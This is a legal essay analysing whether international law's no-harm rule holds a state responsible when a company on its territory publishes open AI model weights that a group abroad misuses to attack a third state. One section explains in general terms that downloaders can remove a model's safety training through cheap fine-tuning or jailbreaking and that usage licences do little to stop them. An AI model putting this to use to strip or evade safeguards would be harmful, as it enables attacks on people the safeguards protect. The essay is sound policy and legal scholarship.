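# Open-weight AI model release and the duty of states not to harm other states

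## What are the no-harm rule and open-weight release?

The no-harm rule requires each state to take due care that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not cause significant harm in other states. It is part of customary international law, which arises from the general practice of states and their belief that the practice is legally required. Arbitrators and courts developed the rule in disputes over matters such as smoke and shared rivers. In an open-weight release, a company that has trained an artificial-intelligence model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. Anyone in any country can then download the weights, run the model and alter it.

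No international court appears to have decided whether a state fails in its duty when it lets a company on its territory release a model's weights openly and someone abroad uses the model to do harm in a third country. Few legal scholars have written on the question directly, so any answer must rely mostly on inference from cases about other hazards.

In a hypothetical case, a company in State A trains a capable model and publishes its weights. State A has the power to regulate the company but does not stop the release. A group in State B, with no tie to the company or to State A's government, downloads the weights, removes the company's safeguards, and uses the model in an attack that injures people in State C. The attack might involve a pathogen or a computer intrusion that shuts down hospitals. In legal terms, State A is the "state of origin", the state in whose territory or under whose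 jurisdiction or control the risky activity takes place. State B may also have duties, but the dispute at issue here is between State C and State A.

### Where the rule comes from

No single treaty contains the no-harm rule for every kind of hazard. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) cite all the main authorities up to the end of the twentieth century. The Commission is a United Nations body of jurists that codifies and develops international law.

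The oldest modern authority is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada. A Canadian company smelted lead and zinc at Trail, British Columbia, just north of the border. In 1926 it raised its smokestacks to 409 feet to disperse the fumes, and the wind carried sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it scorched crops and damaged forests. In 1931 a joint commission proposed compensation of $350,000, which the United States considered too low, and in 1935 the two governments agreed to send the dispute to a tribunal of three. The tribunal awarded another $78,000 for visible damage in 1934 and 1936, but was not persuaded by the American theory of "invisible injury", meaning stunted growth and crops of lower food value. In its final decision, in 1941, it held that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that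 causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It also held that Canada had a duty to ensure that the smelter's operation met this standard, even though a private company ran it.

*Trail Smelter* is influential despite its unusual legal basis. Canada had accepted responsibility for the smelter's conduct, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether a state is responsible for what a private firm does. The arbitrators found no international law on air pollution and drew on American cases between US states. Some scholars do not treat the award as a precedent because its circumstances were so unusual. The facts were also simpler than in the State A case, because the wind carried the fumes from the smelter to the farms and the harm did not depend on a choice by anyone in between.

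In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, stated a broader principle in *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines in Albanian waters. It held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". This helps State C, because the principle covers any act that violates another state's rights, not only pollution. The word "knowingly" helps State A, because a government that did not know what was happening on its territory has at least some basis for a defence.

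States took up the environmental version of the rule in 1972, at the UN conference on the human environment in Stockholm. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration affirms that states have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources, but also that they must see to it that nothing done under their jurisdiction or control damages the environment in other states or in areas that belong to no state. States restated it in 1992 as Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration. Neither declaration is a treaty. According to the International Law Commission, the principle became law through the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. In paragraph 29, the Court treated the duty to respect the environment of other states as part of existing international law. It returned to the subject in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which also concerned the environment.

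The Commission's text, the Prevention Articles, defines harm more broadly, as harm to persons, property or the environment. An injury to a patient in State C therefore counts even without environmental damage. But the articles are narrower in covering only activities that threaten harm "through their physical consequences". This limit may or may not exclude publishing a file.

The Prevention Articles are influential but not binding as a treaty would be. In *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, Pemmaraju (2023), the jurist who steered the draft to completion, recounts that the Commission put the subject on its agenda in 1978 and sent the UN General Assembly 19 articles in 2001, recommending that it adopt them. The Assembly "took note" of them. A claimant in State C's position would therefore have to show that the provision it relies on reflects customary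 law, which is easier for some provisions than for others. The duty of prevention is well established, but Pemmaraju cites a commentator who saw the requirement of an impact assessment as more of a progressive trend.

### Who owes the duty, and what it takes to meet it

The duty falls on the state even when the risky activity is entirely private, but the state is not automatically liable for harm its companies cause. The International Law Commission explains that when private firms carry on the activity, the state's obligation is limited to setting up a suitable regulatory framework and applying it. After a 1986 accident at the Swiss chemical firm Sandoz polluted the Rhine, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not shown due diligence, because it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry well enough to prevent the accident. Similarly, State C's complaint against State A would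 concern what State A's government did or failed to do before the release, and the company's conduct would matter mainly as evidence of that.

The standard of care is due diligence. Under Article 3 of the Prevention Articles, the state of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk of it. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct rather than of result. If State A made reasonable efforts in proportion to the risk and the attack happened anyway, State A has not broken the rule, so State C's casualties alone do not prove a breach.

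It is less clear whether a careless state breaches the rule even if nobody comes to harm. Pemmaraju describes a long disagreement about this. The first jurist in charge of the project proposed that failing to take the required steps should not by itself give other states a right of action. His successor would have allowed redress, but only if the failure led to harm. In *Pulp Mills* (2010) the ICJ went somewhat further than both. Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina without first informing Argentina. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to notify and negotiate but not its substantive duties, and it considered a declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy. But Uruguay's procedural duties came from a 1975 agreement between the two countries, and State A and State C have no such agreement about AI models.

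A government might argue that it took the care its own law allowed. Britain made that argument in the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration, where the United States brought claims over Confederate warships built in British yards. Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments "ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns", while the United States wanted diligence in proportion to the magnitude of the matter. The International Law Commission reads the tribunal as leaning towards the American definition, and quotes the tribunal's complaint that Britain had overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. *Alabama* concerned neutrality in wartime, so it governs the State A case only by analogy, though the analogy is close. If it holds, State A cannot defend itself by saying that no statute gave its officials power over the publication of weights.

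The degree of care required depends on the hazard. An activity with a small chance of catastrophe calls for stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement than an ordinary factory does. The standard also changes over time, and a state has to keep up with technology to meet it. It depends on a state's means as well. The Commission's standard is what one would expect of "a good Government", and it expects more of a rich state with well-developed institutions than of a poor one, though it requires some vigilance from every state. If State A has companies able to train capable models, it will usually face a more demanding standard. The Prevention Articles also list specific steps, such as prior authorisation and risk assessment. They provide for consultation with the states likely to be affected, which have a right to take part but cannot veto the activity.

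### "Risk" and "significant" harm

The duty of prevention applies only to activities that carry a risk of causing significant transboundary harm. The International Law Commission defines that phrase as a whole because it wants the probability of an accident and the size of its effects considered together. The definition includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which is the usual profile of what the Commission calls ultrahazardous activities, and a high probability of harm that is significant but not disastrous. Because the definition uses the word "includes", activities between these two can also qualify. It excludes activities with a very low probability of harm that would be merely significant. The Commission reasons that without such a cut-off, states would owe duties of prevention over virtually any activity.

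A model could in principle pose either kind of risk. Its help with a pathogen would be unlikely but disastrous, while its help with everyday computer intrusions would be likely but less harmful. State C needs to show only one of these risks.

"Significant" harm must be more than "detectable" but need not be "serious" or "substantial". The Commission therefore set a lower threshold than the *Trail Smelter* tribunal, which referred to serious consequence. The harm must have a real detrimental effect on something like human health, industry, property or agriculture, and the effect must be measurable by factual and objective standards. An attack that closed hospitals would easily meet this test. A general loss of trust in online information would meet it less easily, because it is hard to measure and even harder to locate in one state. The Commission also concedes that deciding what is "significant"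 involves a value judgement, which can change as knowledge does.

The state of origin and the injured state need not share a border. This was already true for pollution on the high seas, so the no-harm rule can apply even if State A and State C are on different continents.

Under the Prevention Articles, risk is an objective matter that depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known when the activity took place. Harm does not prove that there was a risk if no such observer could have foreseen it. An activity may be risky even if the people in charge underestimated the danger or were unaware of it. An activity that began safely may also become risky later, as when an earthquake weakens a sound reservoir. States do not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences. But the International Law Commission adds a continuing obligation to find out which activities on their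 territory are dangerous, so State A cannot excuse itself by failing to investigate.

### What a company gives away with the weights

A trained model consists, for practical purposes, of program code that describes its structure and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that fill in that structure. Training the weights takes enormous resources, but the result is a set of files. Anyone with those files and suitable computers can run the model without contacting the company that made it.

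*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, explains that anyone who downloads the weights can also copy them and pass them on indefinitely. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour, at very little cost compared with the original training. Fine-tuning is the main reason people want open weights, because it lets a hospital or a law firm adapt a general model to its own work. The group in State B uses it to remove the safeguards. A model's refusal to help with an attack is largely learned in training, and further training can undo it. Another route is jailbreaking, which means getting past the safeguards without retraining, typically with cleverly worded requests. Özcan and colleagues report that even harmless-looking fine-tuning sometimes weakens safeguards unintentionally, and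 that standard tests often miss the change. The group in the hypothetical case therefore needs no unusual skill to remove the safeguards.

The company may attach a licence that forbids certain uses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that such licences achieve much, citing allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work despite explicit prohibitions in the licence.

The weights of a hosted model, by contrast, stay on servers that the developer controls. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Governments can also order the developer to restrict access. According to the National Law Review, on June 12, 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1 with additional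 safeguards. The order worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models. A similar order could not cut off access to copies of open weights that are already on computers abroad.

Open-weight release is also less than full open source, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In software, open source means that others can inspect, rebuild and redistribute the whole product. Many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full training code, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the model from scratch. Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, is an exception because it releases its training data as well as its weights. Training data helps scientists understand why a model behaves as it does, but an attacker needs only the weights, so the difference matters little for State C.

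### How widely people use open weights

Hugging Face, an online repository, is the main global platform for sharing model weights, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models there. By March 2026 those models had been downloaded 2.04 billion times, six times the total a year earlier. Models from Chinese developers accounted for 1.15 billion of these downloads, those from American developers for 723 million and those from European developers for 163 million. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 942 million.

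Later figures are larger but less consistent. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, gives 3 billion as the cumulative total across all platforms and about 2.045 billion as the Hugging Face figure for 2026. The cumulative reading is safer. Both accounts give 418 million downloads for Google's models in 2026 and 227 million for Meta's.

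Download counts can overstate or understate how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so one company's automated tests may add many downloads to the total. A cloud provider, though, can download a model once and serve it to any number of customers. More important for the no-harm rule, about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand track are of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which are small by current standards. The most capable open models are far larger and account for a much smaller share, so the billions of downloads are a poor measure of how far a dangerous capability would spread.

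Counts of modified versions are more relevant to the legal problem, because the group in State B would be making such a version. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to Rai. Hugging Face counts 151,448 on its own site, and Constellation Research quotes its finding that developers added roughly 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026. Most of these will be ordinary adaptations, but they show that altering someone else's model is routine, and any government permitting a release should expect it.

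Actual use is harder to measure. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimates that open models account for about a third of real-world AI usage and 4% of the revenue. Use on private machines goes unreported, so any estimate of open models' share of usage is rough.

On these numbers, State A would most likely be China or the United States. But Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of its downloads to models from individuals or groups with no clear geographic base. Many of those models will be modified versions of a large company's model. If the group in State B had started from one of these modified versions, State C would first have to establish which state the release came from, and whether its complaint was against the state where the original developer published the model or the state where someone later modified and reposted the weights.

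## Does the rule reach the publication of model weights?

Courts and diplomats developed the no-harm rule mostly for physical hazards such as leaks, fires, floods and explosions, and publishing model weights does not directly create any of these. An open-weight release easily fits most of Article 1's description of the activities the Prevention Articles cover, but Article 1 also requires that the harm come about through the activity's "physical consequences". Under the Commission's explanation of those words, a release that leads to harm only because someone abroad misuses the model probably falls outside the articles. Customary law may still cover such a release, because the Commission adopted the limit to keep its project manageable and did not present it as a limit on customary law.

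### The criteria that a release meets

The International Law Commission identifies four criteria for an activity to fall under the articles. International law must not prohibit the activity. The activity must take place in a state's territory or otherwise under that state's jurisdiction or control. It must carry a risk of significant transboundary harm, and that harm must come from the activity's physical consequences.

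The articles apply only to activities that international law does not prohibit, because the Commission wanted to keep the topic apart from the law of state responsibility, which deals with wrongful acts. This makes State C's task easier, because State C can demand precautions without showing that international law forbids the publication of weights, and no treaty appears to forbid it. Relying on the articles also does not prevent State C from arguing later that the activity was prohibited. If State A neglects its precautions, it is in breach, but that does not make the company's publication illegal under international law.

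The articles never mention software, but that omission does not exclude AI. The Commission considered adding a list of hazardous activities and decided against it, partly because new technology would soon make any list out of date. It also thought that, outside a few fields such as nuclear power, risk depends mainly on the particular application, its context and how it is operated. State C therefore cannot simply declare open models hazardous as a class, and would have to show that this model, released in this way, was dangerous.

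Whether a given release carries enough risk depends on evidence about what the model can do. The requirement that harm be "transboundary" adds little difficulty. The Commission uses the word to exclude activities that can harm only the state where they take place, and publishing weights that anyone in the world can download could also harm other states.

### Which state is the state of origin?

The territorial criterion is easy to apply when the company, its computers and the download site are all in State A, but they may be in different states. For example, State A's company might rent computers in State D to train the model, then upload the weights to a repository with servers in State E.

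The International Law Commission gives territory more weight than the other two possible links, jurisdiction and control. It treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction, and territorial jurisdiction prevails when several states' jurisdictions compete. Jurisdiction also extends beyond territory to any activity that international law authorises a state to regulate, which can include what its own companies do abroad. Control applies to governments that hold power without a legal right to it, as South Africa did in Namibia, and has little bearing on a software company.

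Much therefore depends on what counts as the activity. If it is publication, it happens in State E, where the files go online, and also in State A, where the company's staff decide to release the model and send the files. State D has a weaker connection because its computers only produced the weights, and training a model without releasing it does not expose anyone to misuse by strangers who download it. State D's connection would be stronger if a court treated training and release as a single activity.

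The articles' definition of the state of origin covers activities that "are planned or are carried out", but the definition that the International Law Commission (1998) adopted on first reading referred only to activities "carried out" in a state. The word "planned" was most likely added to cover projects that have not started yet, as a rule about prevention should. State C could also argue that it refers to the place where the planning happens, which would point to the company's headquarters, but State C hardly needs that argument because State A can regulate the company anyway.

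If State A's only link to the release were the company's nationality, it could successfully argue that territorial jurisdiction prevails and that the servers are in State E. But if staff in State A decided on the release and uploaded the files, State A has a territorial link too, and the Commission's preference for territorial jurisdiction gives no basis for choosing between the two states. Where states have concurrent jurisdiction, the Commission requires each to comply individually and, when appropriate, jointly with the others. State A and State E would then both be states of origin, and State A would still have the duty even if the company rented a server abroad. A court might hesitate to go this far, since the Commission's 1998 examples of overlapping jurisdiction were ships in coastal waters rather than files on a network.

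The same approach works for modified versions. If someone in State F fine-tunes the model and posts the result, that posting is a new activity and State F is its state of origin. The original release remains an activity of State A's company on State A's territory. State C could complain about both, but in its case against State A it would have to account for someone else's decision to modify and post the model. If nobody can determine where the modifier was, State A may be the only government State C can pursue.

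### What "physical consequences" means

The International Law Commission wanted to exclude harm that states cause one another through monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, such as the losses exporters suffer when a neighbouring country devalues its currency. It thought the most effective way to do that was to require physical consequences.

The members had disagreed about how far the subject should extend. Walton recounts in *Duties Owed*, a 2017 article on cyber attacks, that some wanted to include restrictive economic policies or medical and biological research. Others argued against covering the harm done by newspaper articles, devaluations and legitimate competition. Of these examples, newspaper articles are the closest to model weights, because they too are published information that strangers may act on. The requirement of physical consequences appears to have excluded harm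 from newspaper articles.

The Commission describes the necessary link between an activity and its consequence as one "of a very specific type". The consequence must flow from a physical quality inherent in the activity. In the Commission's example, a state stockpiles weapons. The articles cover the risk that the stockpile will blow up by accident, because its contents are explosive or incendiary. They do not cover the state's possible use of the weapons in a war, because the Commission does not consider the war a consequence of storing them.

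The attack on State C resembles the war more than the explosion, because someone has to decide to use the model to do harm, just as someone has to decide to fire the weapons. It is hard to find an equivalent of the accident, because stored weights do not ignite or leak into a river. A model that malfunctions for an honest user is closer to an accident, but the user must still choose to run it.

### The words that the Commission removed

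The International Law Commission's 1998 commentary contained two phrases that would have helped State A. It described the consequence as arising "in response to a natural law", and it added that consequences must flow from the activity's physical quality, "not from an intervening policy decision". Both phrases were still in the draft that the International Law Commission (2001) circulated on 1 June that year. The Commission dropped them from the final text, which it adopted at the same annual session, and the final commentary does not explain why.

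A lawyer for State C would argue that the Commission cut the phrases most damaging to State C's claim because it had come to doubt them. This is possible, but the cut is weak evidence for it. The Commission kept the requirement of a physical quality. It also kept the weapons example, which makes little sense unless a later decision to use the weapons breaks the link. The Commission trimmed other passages between June and the final version, including a paragraph about states that briefly take control of events in another country, so it may have cut the phrases for length.

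State A would gain little if the missing words were still in the text. "Policy decision" suggests a choice by a government, such as going to war, and the group in State B is a private gang committing a crime. Even in 1998, State C could have argued that the phrase did not describe such people. The weapons example, which remains in the final text, is a bigger problem for State C than the missing words ever were.

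### Two ways to read a release

State A argues that a release is a transfer of data, and that the files have no physical quality of the kind the Commission had in mind. The data centre where the company trained the model and the cables that carry the files are physical, but the attack does not result from the data centre's heat or the cables' electrical signals. If signals in a cable were sufficient, every email would be an activity with physical consequences.

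State C would point to the final harm. People die of an infection, or patients die because a hospital's machines have stopped, and these are physical consequences on any ordinary use of the words. The requirement that the activity itself be physical appears only in the commentary, not in Article 1. Its stated purpose was to exclude monetary and socio-economic policy, which has nothing to do with a pathogen. The International Law Commission also observes in its opening remarks that people can now trace causes through "several intermediate links", and it treats this as a reason for more precaution.

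State C's reading is too broad. It would cover microbiology textbooks and newspaper articles, since either can contribute to a death. It would also cover a weapons stockpile because the weapons might be used in war, and war causes physical harm. The Commission expressly ruled out covering stockpiles on that ground.

But State A's reading is not quite right either, because it relies too much on the fact that weights are data. A computer worm is data too. If a company in State A released a worm that spread by itself and disabled pumps in State C, it would be odd to say that the damage did not arise from the nature of the worm, which does what its code makes it do without a further decision by anyone. Weights, by contrast, do nothing until a person runs them and gives the model a task. This need for a further human decision is a better reason for keeping weights outside the articles than their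 lack of mass, and it fits the weapons example.

On balance, State A has the better argument under the articles, at least where the harm comes from deliberate misuse. State C therefore needs a basis in customary law that does not depend on the Commission's definition.

### The *Corfu Channel* duty

The most obvious alternative is the duty in *Corfu Channel*, which concerns acts that violate other states' rights and requires neither physical consequences nor significant harm. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, apply it directly to AI. On their account, the duty can cover harmful acts by private persons, and it is enough that the state should have known of them. They imagine a state that lets its companies use facial-recognition software on ethnic groups abroad that the software was never trained to recognise. They argue that the state should have known that the rights of others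 were at risk, because AI's failures in such conditions are well documented.

In that example, though, companies based in the state run the software themselves, whereas here the group in State B runs the model in State B. Only the publication happens on State A's territory, and publication alone does not violate any right of State C. Coco and Dias describe the duty as one to prevent and stop acts that emanate from the state's own territory. This attack emanates from State B's territory, so State B's government has the clearest *Corfu Channel* duty.

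State C could reply that the group used State A's territory if it downloaded the weights from a server there. The ICJ's wording does not require the final act to take place on that territory. But this connection is weak, and it does not exist if the group got its copy from a mirror site in State B or on a hard drive from an acquaintance.

The duty would fit a hosted model much better. If the group had sent its requests to the company's servers in State A, those servers would have carried out part of the attack as it happened. *Corfu Channel* therefore seems to apply more readily to a model that its developer can switch off than to one that nobody can switch off. This result is awkward for anyone who thinks the second kind is more dangerous, but it follows because the rule concerns the use of territory.

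### Is there a general duty of diligence?

State C would have a stronger case if international law imposed a general duty on each state to take care that no serious harm of any kind reaches other states from its territory. State C would then not need the argument about physical consequences, and the place from which the attack was launched would matter less. Writers on cyber attacks have supported parts of such a duty, but generally not all of it.

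Coco and Dias see diligence as a standard of conduct that appears in a "patchwork" of separate obligations, such as the duties to prevent genocide and marine pollution. The no-harm rule is one of these obligations, though a broad one. They think it applies to AI, and they argue that state practice supports applying it to at least some non-physical harm. Their examples are revenue lost through the drawing of boundaries, anxiety about possible nuclear damage and the cost of relocating a population.

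These examples do not help State C, because they concern the kind of harm that counts, and State C's harm is already physical. State C needs authority that the rule can cover a non-physical activity. Running a nuclear plant is a physical activity, even when the harm it causes is anxiety.

Two treaties that Coco and Dias cite are more relevant, because they deal with signals. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union requires members to prevent electrical installations from disrupting telecommunications in other member states. A 1936 convention on broadcasting requires its parties to ensure that transmissions from their territory do not incite war. These treaties show that states have sometimes accepted responsibility for information that leaves their territory, but they did so by treaty, for the states that joined. Also, a broadcast that incites war is objectionable in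 itself, while most uses of a published model are harmless.

In discussing particular breaches, Coco and Dias write about liability for the use of AI in a state's territory, for example to steal data or spread disinformation abroad. Their chapter, written in 2021, does not address a company that publishes a model but takes no part in its use.

Walton proposes instead that a state should have to pay for significant harm it causes across a border, even if the act that caused the harm was lawful. The state would break international law only if it then refused to pay. Her concern is attacks that a state itself sponsors but that are too mild to count as a use of force or an unlawful intervention. Her leading example is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed about 3,000 computers and 800 servers and which the United States attributed to North Korea. Her proposal imposes liability for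 harm, whereas the Prevention Articles impose a duty of care. It could therefore be harsher on State A, which might owe compensation even if it had been careful. But State A does not sponsor the attack, so it is not the kind of defendant she has in mind.

Her historical evidence is still useful to State C because it shows states taking responsibility outside pollution cases. In 1968 Switzerland agreed to compensate Liechtenstein after a Swiss artillery unit fired shells over the border by mistake. In 1949 Austria protested to Hungary about landmines near their border, and it invoked a principle of good-neighbourliness when mines exploded in Austria nearly two decades later. In 1955 the United States agreed to pay Japan for the effects of nuclear tests in the Pacific, including damage to its fish market. However, these cases all arose from something a government did and all involved explosives,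 so they extend the rule beyond environmental harm only to other physical hazards.

A passage that both works rely on supports only half of what State C needs to show. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the jurist first in charge of the Commission's project, wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to confine the topic to ecology or to any other subcategory of "physical uses of territory". That defeats the argument that the rule is only about the environment. But in the same report, as Walton's footnote records, he noted a general expectation that the topic would cover all *physical* uses of territory with physical effects abroad.

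State C may find more support in the work of Xue Hanqin, a Chinese jurist whose 2003 book on transboundary damage Walton follows. Xue requires a proximate link between the activity and the damage, but the link need not be physical. This would help State C, but it is a scholar's statement of the law, and the state practice that Walton collects includes no case in which a government accepted responsibility for publishing information.

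Critics such as Neil McDonald, whose 2019 article on due diligence Coco and Dias cite, deny that the general duty exists. For them, diligence describes how hard a state must try to perform a duty it already has, so a claimant must first identify that duty. Coco and Dias largely agree, but the two sides differ on how wide the existing duties are, and in particular on whether the no-harm rule already covers digital activities. According to Walton, the French international lawyer Alain Pellet goes further on the related question of liability, concluding that outside the environmental context, customary law does not support the kind she proposes. If he is right, her proposal fails, but a duty of care over other hazards might survive.

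Governments have not settled the matter. Coco and Dias report that Finland, France and the Netherlands have each referred to due diligence in cyberspace both as a principle and as an obligation. These statements are some evidence of what governments believe the law to be, but a customary rule needs support from far more states. The statements were also about computer networks rather than AI models.

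The International Law Commission added due diligence to its programme of work in 2025 and put Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, in charge of the topic (*Due diligence in international law*, 2025). In a lecture on the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, she asks whether the Court has allowed for a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or has kept diligence as a standard attached to some other obligation. Her first report, published in 2026, acknowledges a lack of clarity, according to *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, called the subject one of the most complex in contemporary international law in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026). State C could make the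 argument in good faith today, but it could not tell a court that the point was settled.

### The 2025 climate opinion

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has recently widened the no-harm rule in one respect. In paragraph 134 of its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (23 July 2025), the Court wrote that the duty of prevention is "not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm". According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, this passage confirms that the rule also applies to global environmental concerns, whereas all of the Court's earlier judgments on the rule came from disputes about environmental effects across a border.

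State C can make some use of this. Greenhouse gases from many sources mix in the atmosphere and cause harm all over the world, unlike the fumes in *Trail Smelter*, which travelled from one chimney to one victim. Published weights also spread everywhere, with no particular destination. If State A objected that nothing passed directly from its territory to State C, the climate opinion would be a good answer.

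The opinion does not resolve the more serious objections. The Court was dealing with the climate system, which is part of the environment, and did not need to decide whether the duty covers other kinds of hazard. Emissions are physical and warm the planet whatever anyone does afterwards, whereas in the State A case a criminal's choice comes between the release and the harm. The opinion relaxes the requirement that harm be direct in a setting where all the intermediate steps were natural processes. Applying it where one of those steps is a person's choice would extend it considerably.

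### The right to life

Human rights law has a different starting point, which is the danger to people's lives, and the kind of thing that endangers them matters less. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI on this ground. Their concern is human extinction, a much larger danger than the attack on State C, but several steps of their argument would apply to either.

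They begin with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay when serious or irreversible harm is possible. They then turn to the right to life, which binds states and not companies, but obliges states to protect people from threats created by others, including private firms. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, requires due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable threats" and considers that a state can violate the duty even if nobody dies. The threat does not have to come from a human being. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to natural disasters, and to dangerous activities such as operating a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes.

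Druzin and colleagues rely mainly on a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights to argue that a state's duties extend to people in other countries. The court held that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people outside its territory if activities originating within it cause the damage. Druzin and colleagues say this principle "clearly" covers AI.

"Clearly" is too strong. The Inter-American opinion was about the environment, and it came from a regional court interpreting a regional treaty. Human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's jurisdiction, and patients in State C are not ordinarily within State A's. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that people abroad do not come within a state's jurisdiction just because its greenhouse-gas emissions affect them. Even under the Inter-American approach,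 a claimant would have to show that publishing weights is an "activity" in the same sense as the projects that court had in mind, though the claimant would not face a commentary requiring a physical quality.

The precautionary principle is also less firm than the argument needs. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a weaker interpretation, under which the principle permits but does not oblige a government to restrict a suspected danger. Under that interpretation, the principle would protect State A from a trade complaint if it blocked the release, but would not help State C if State A allowed it.

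The right to life does have a practical advantage because courts and monitoring bodies already exist to hear complaints about it, whereas a state may be unable to bring a no-harm claim before any court unless the other side has consented. The most obvious complainants are State A's own residents. They are clearly within its jurisdiction, and people who might attack them can also obtain a model published to the whole world. If the residents persuaded a court that the right to life required controls on the release, State C would benefit from those controls without having to prove that State A owed it anything.

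## How much danger does a release add, and can a state foresee it?

State A has to take precautions only against risks it knew or should have known about when its company published the weights. By late July 2026, public tests had shown that a leading open model could sometimes attack a weakly defended computer network on its own, so a government could hardly call that danger unforeseeable. There is less evidence about biological attacks. The danger added by any one release is also hard to estimate, because it depends on which other models people can already get.

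### The properly informed observer

The test of foreseeability comes from the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 1 (paragraph 16 in the June 2001 draft), not from the articles themselves. The test is what a "properly informed observer" knew or should have known, so its minister's sincere belief that the model was harmless does not help State A if competent testers would have found otherwise.

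The timing matters because AI research moves quickly. A test run a year after the release helps State C only if an observer could have run it, or predicted its result, before the release. The duty can also begin later, if new scientific knowledge reveals a danger in something that had seemed safe. That makes sense for a dam, whose owner can reinforce it or drain the reservoir, but State A can do much less about weights that thousands of people have already copied.

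### Marginal risk

The articles cover activities that involve a risk of *causing* harm. State A could argue from the word "causing" that only the danger the release adds should count. This added danger, called marginal risk, is the difference between what people can do with the released model and what they could already do with other models and tools.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance each month of an attack that kills 10,000 people is 0.05% without the release and 0.2% with it. The increase of 0.15 percentage points, multiplied by 10,000 deaths, comes to 15 expected deaths a month. The release adds 90 expected deaths in total if another developer would publish an equivalent model in six months anyway, and none if an equivalent model is already public.

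Expected deaths are an average over very different outcomes. In this example, there is roughly a 99.1% chance that the release makes no difference and a 0.9% chance that it leads to 10,000 deaths. Article 2 covers a small chance of disaster, among other risks, but the Commission gives no figure for the lowest probability that counts.

State C would object to counting the danger as zero when an equivalent model is already public. The Commission's definition combines the probability of harm with its size, and the commentary contains no instruction to subtract the risk that others have created. On that reading, a model that could help kill 10,000 people is hazardous however many similar models exist. But State A's reading fits the word "causing" better, and a state that blocked a redundant release would protect nobody. Whether State A can also argue that another state would have allowed the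 release anyway is a question about causation.

The six months in the illustration are how long the world would otherwise have waited for an equally capable open model. If State A's company publishes a model as good as the best closed ones, the usual lag between closed and open models gives a rough estimate of that wait.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test scores into one index of AI capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag had grown slightly from around three months in October 2025. But the index is imprecise. Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, scored 151.6 with a margin of error from about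 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score of 158.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures imply a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and two of them used non-public problems, whose answers are harder for a developer to train on.

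A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI estimates a model's chance of solving a task from the gap between the model's ability score and the task's difficulty, with a chance of one half when the two are equal. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

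State C is more concerned with attacks on computers than with mathematics. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares how well open and closed models do at such attacks. It uses 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, from ones suited to a technically minded novice to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

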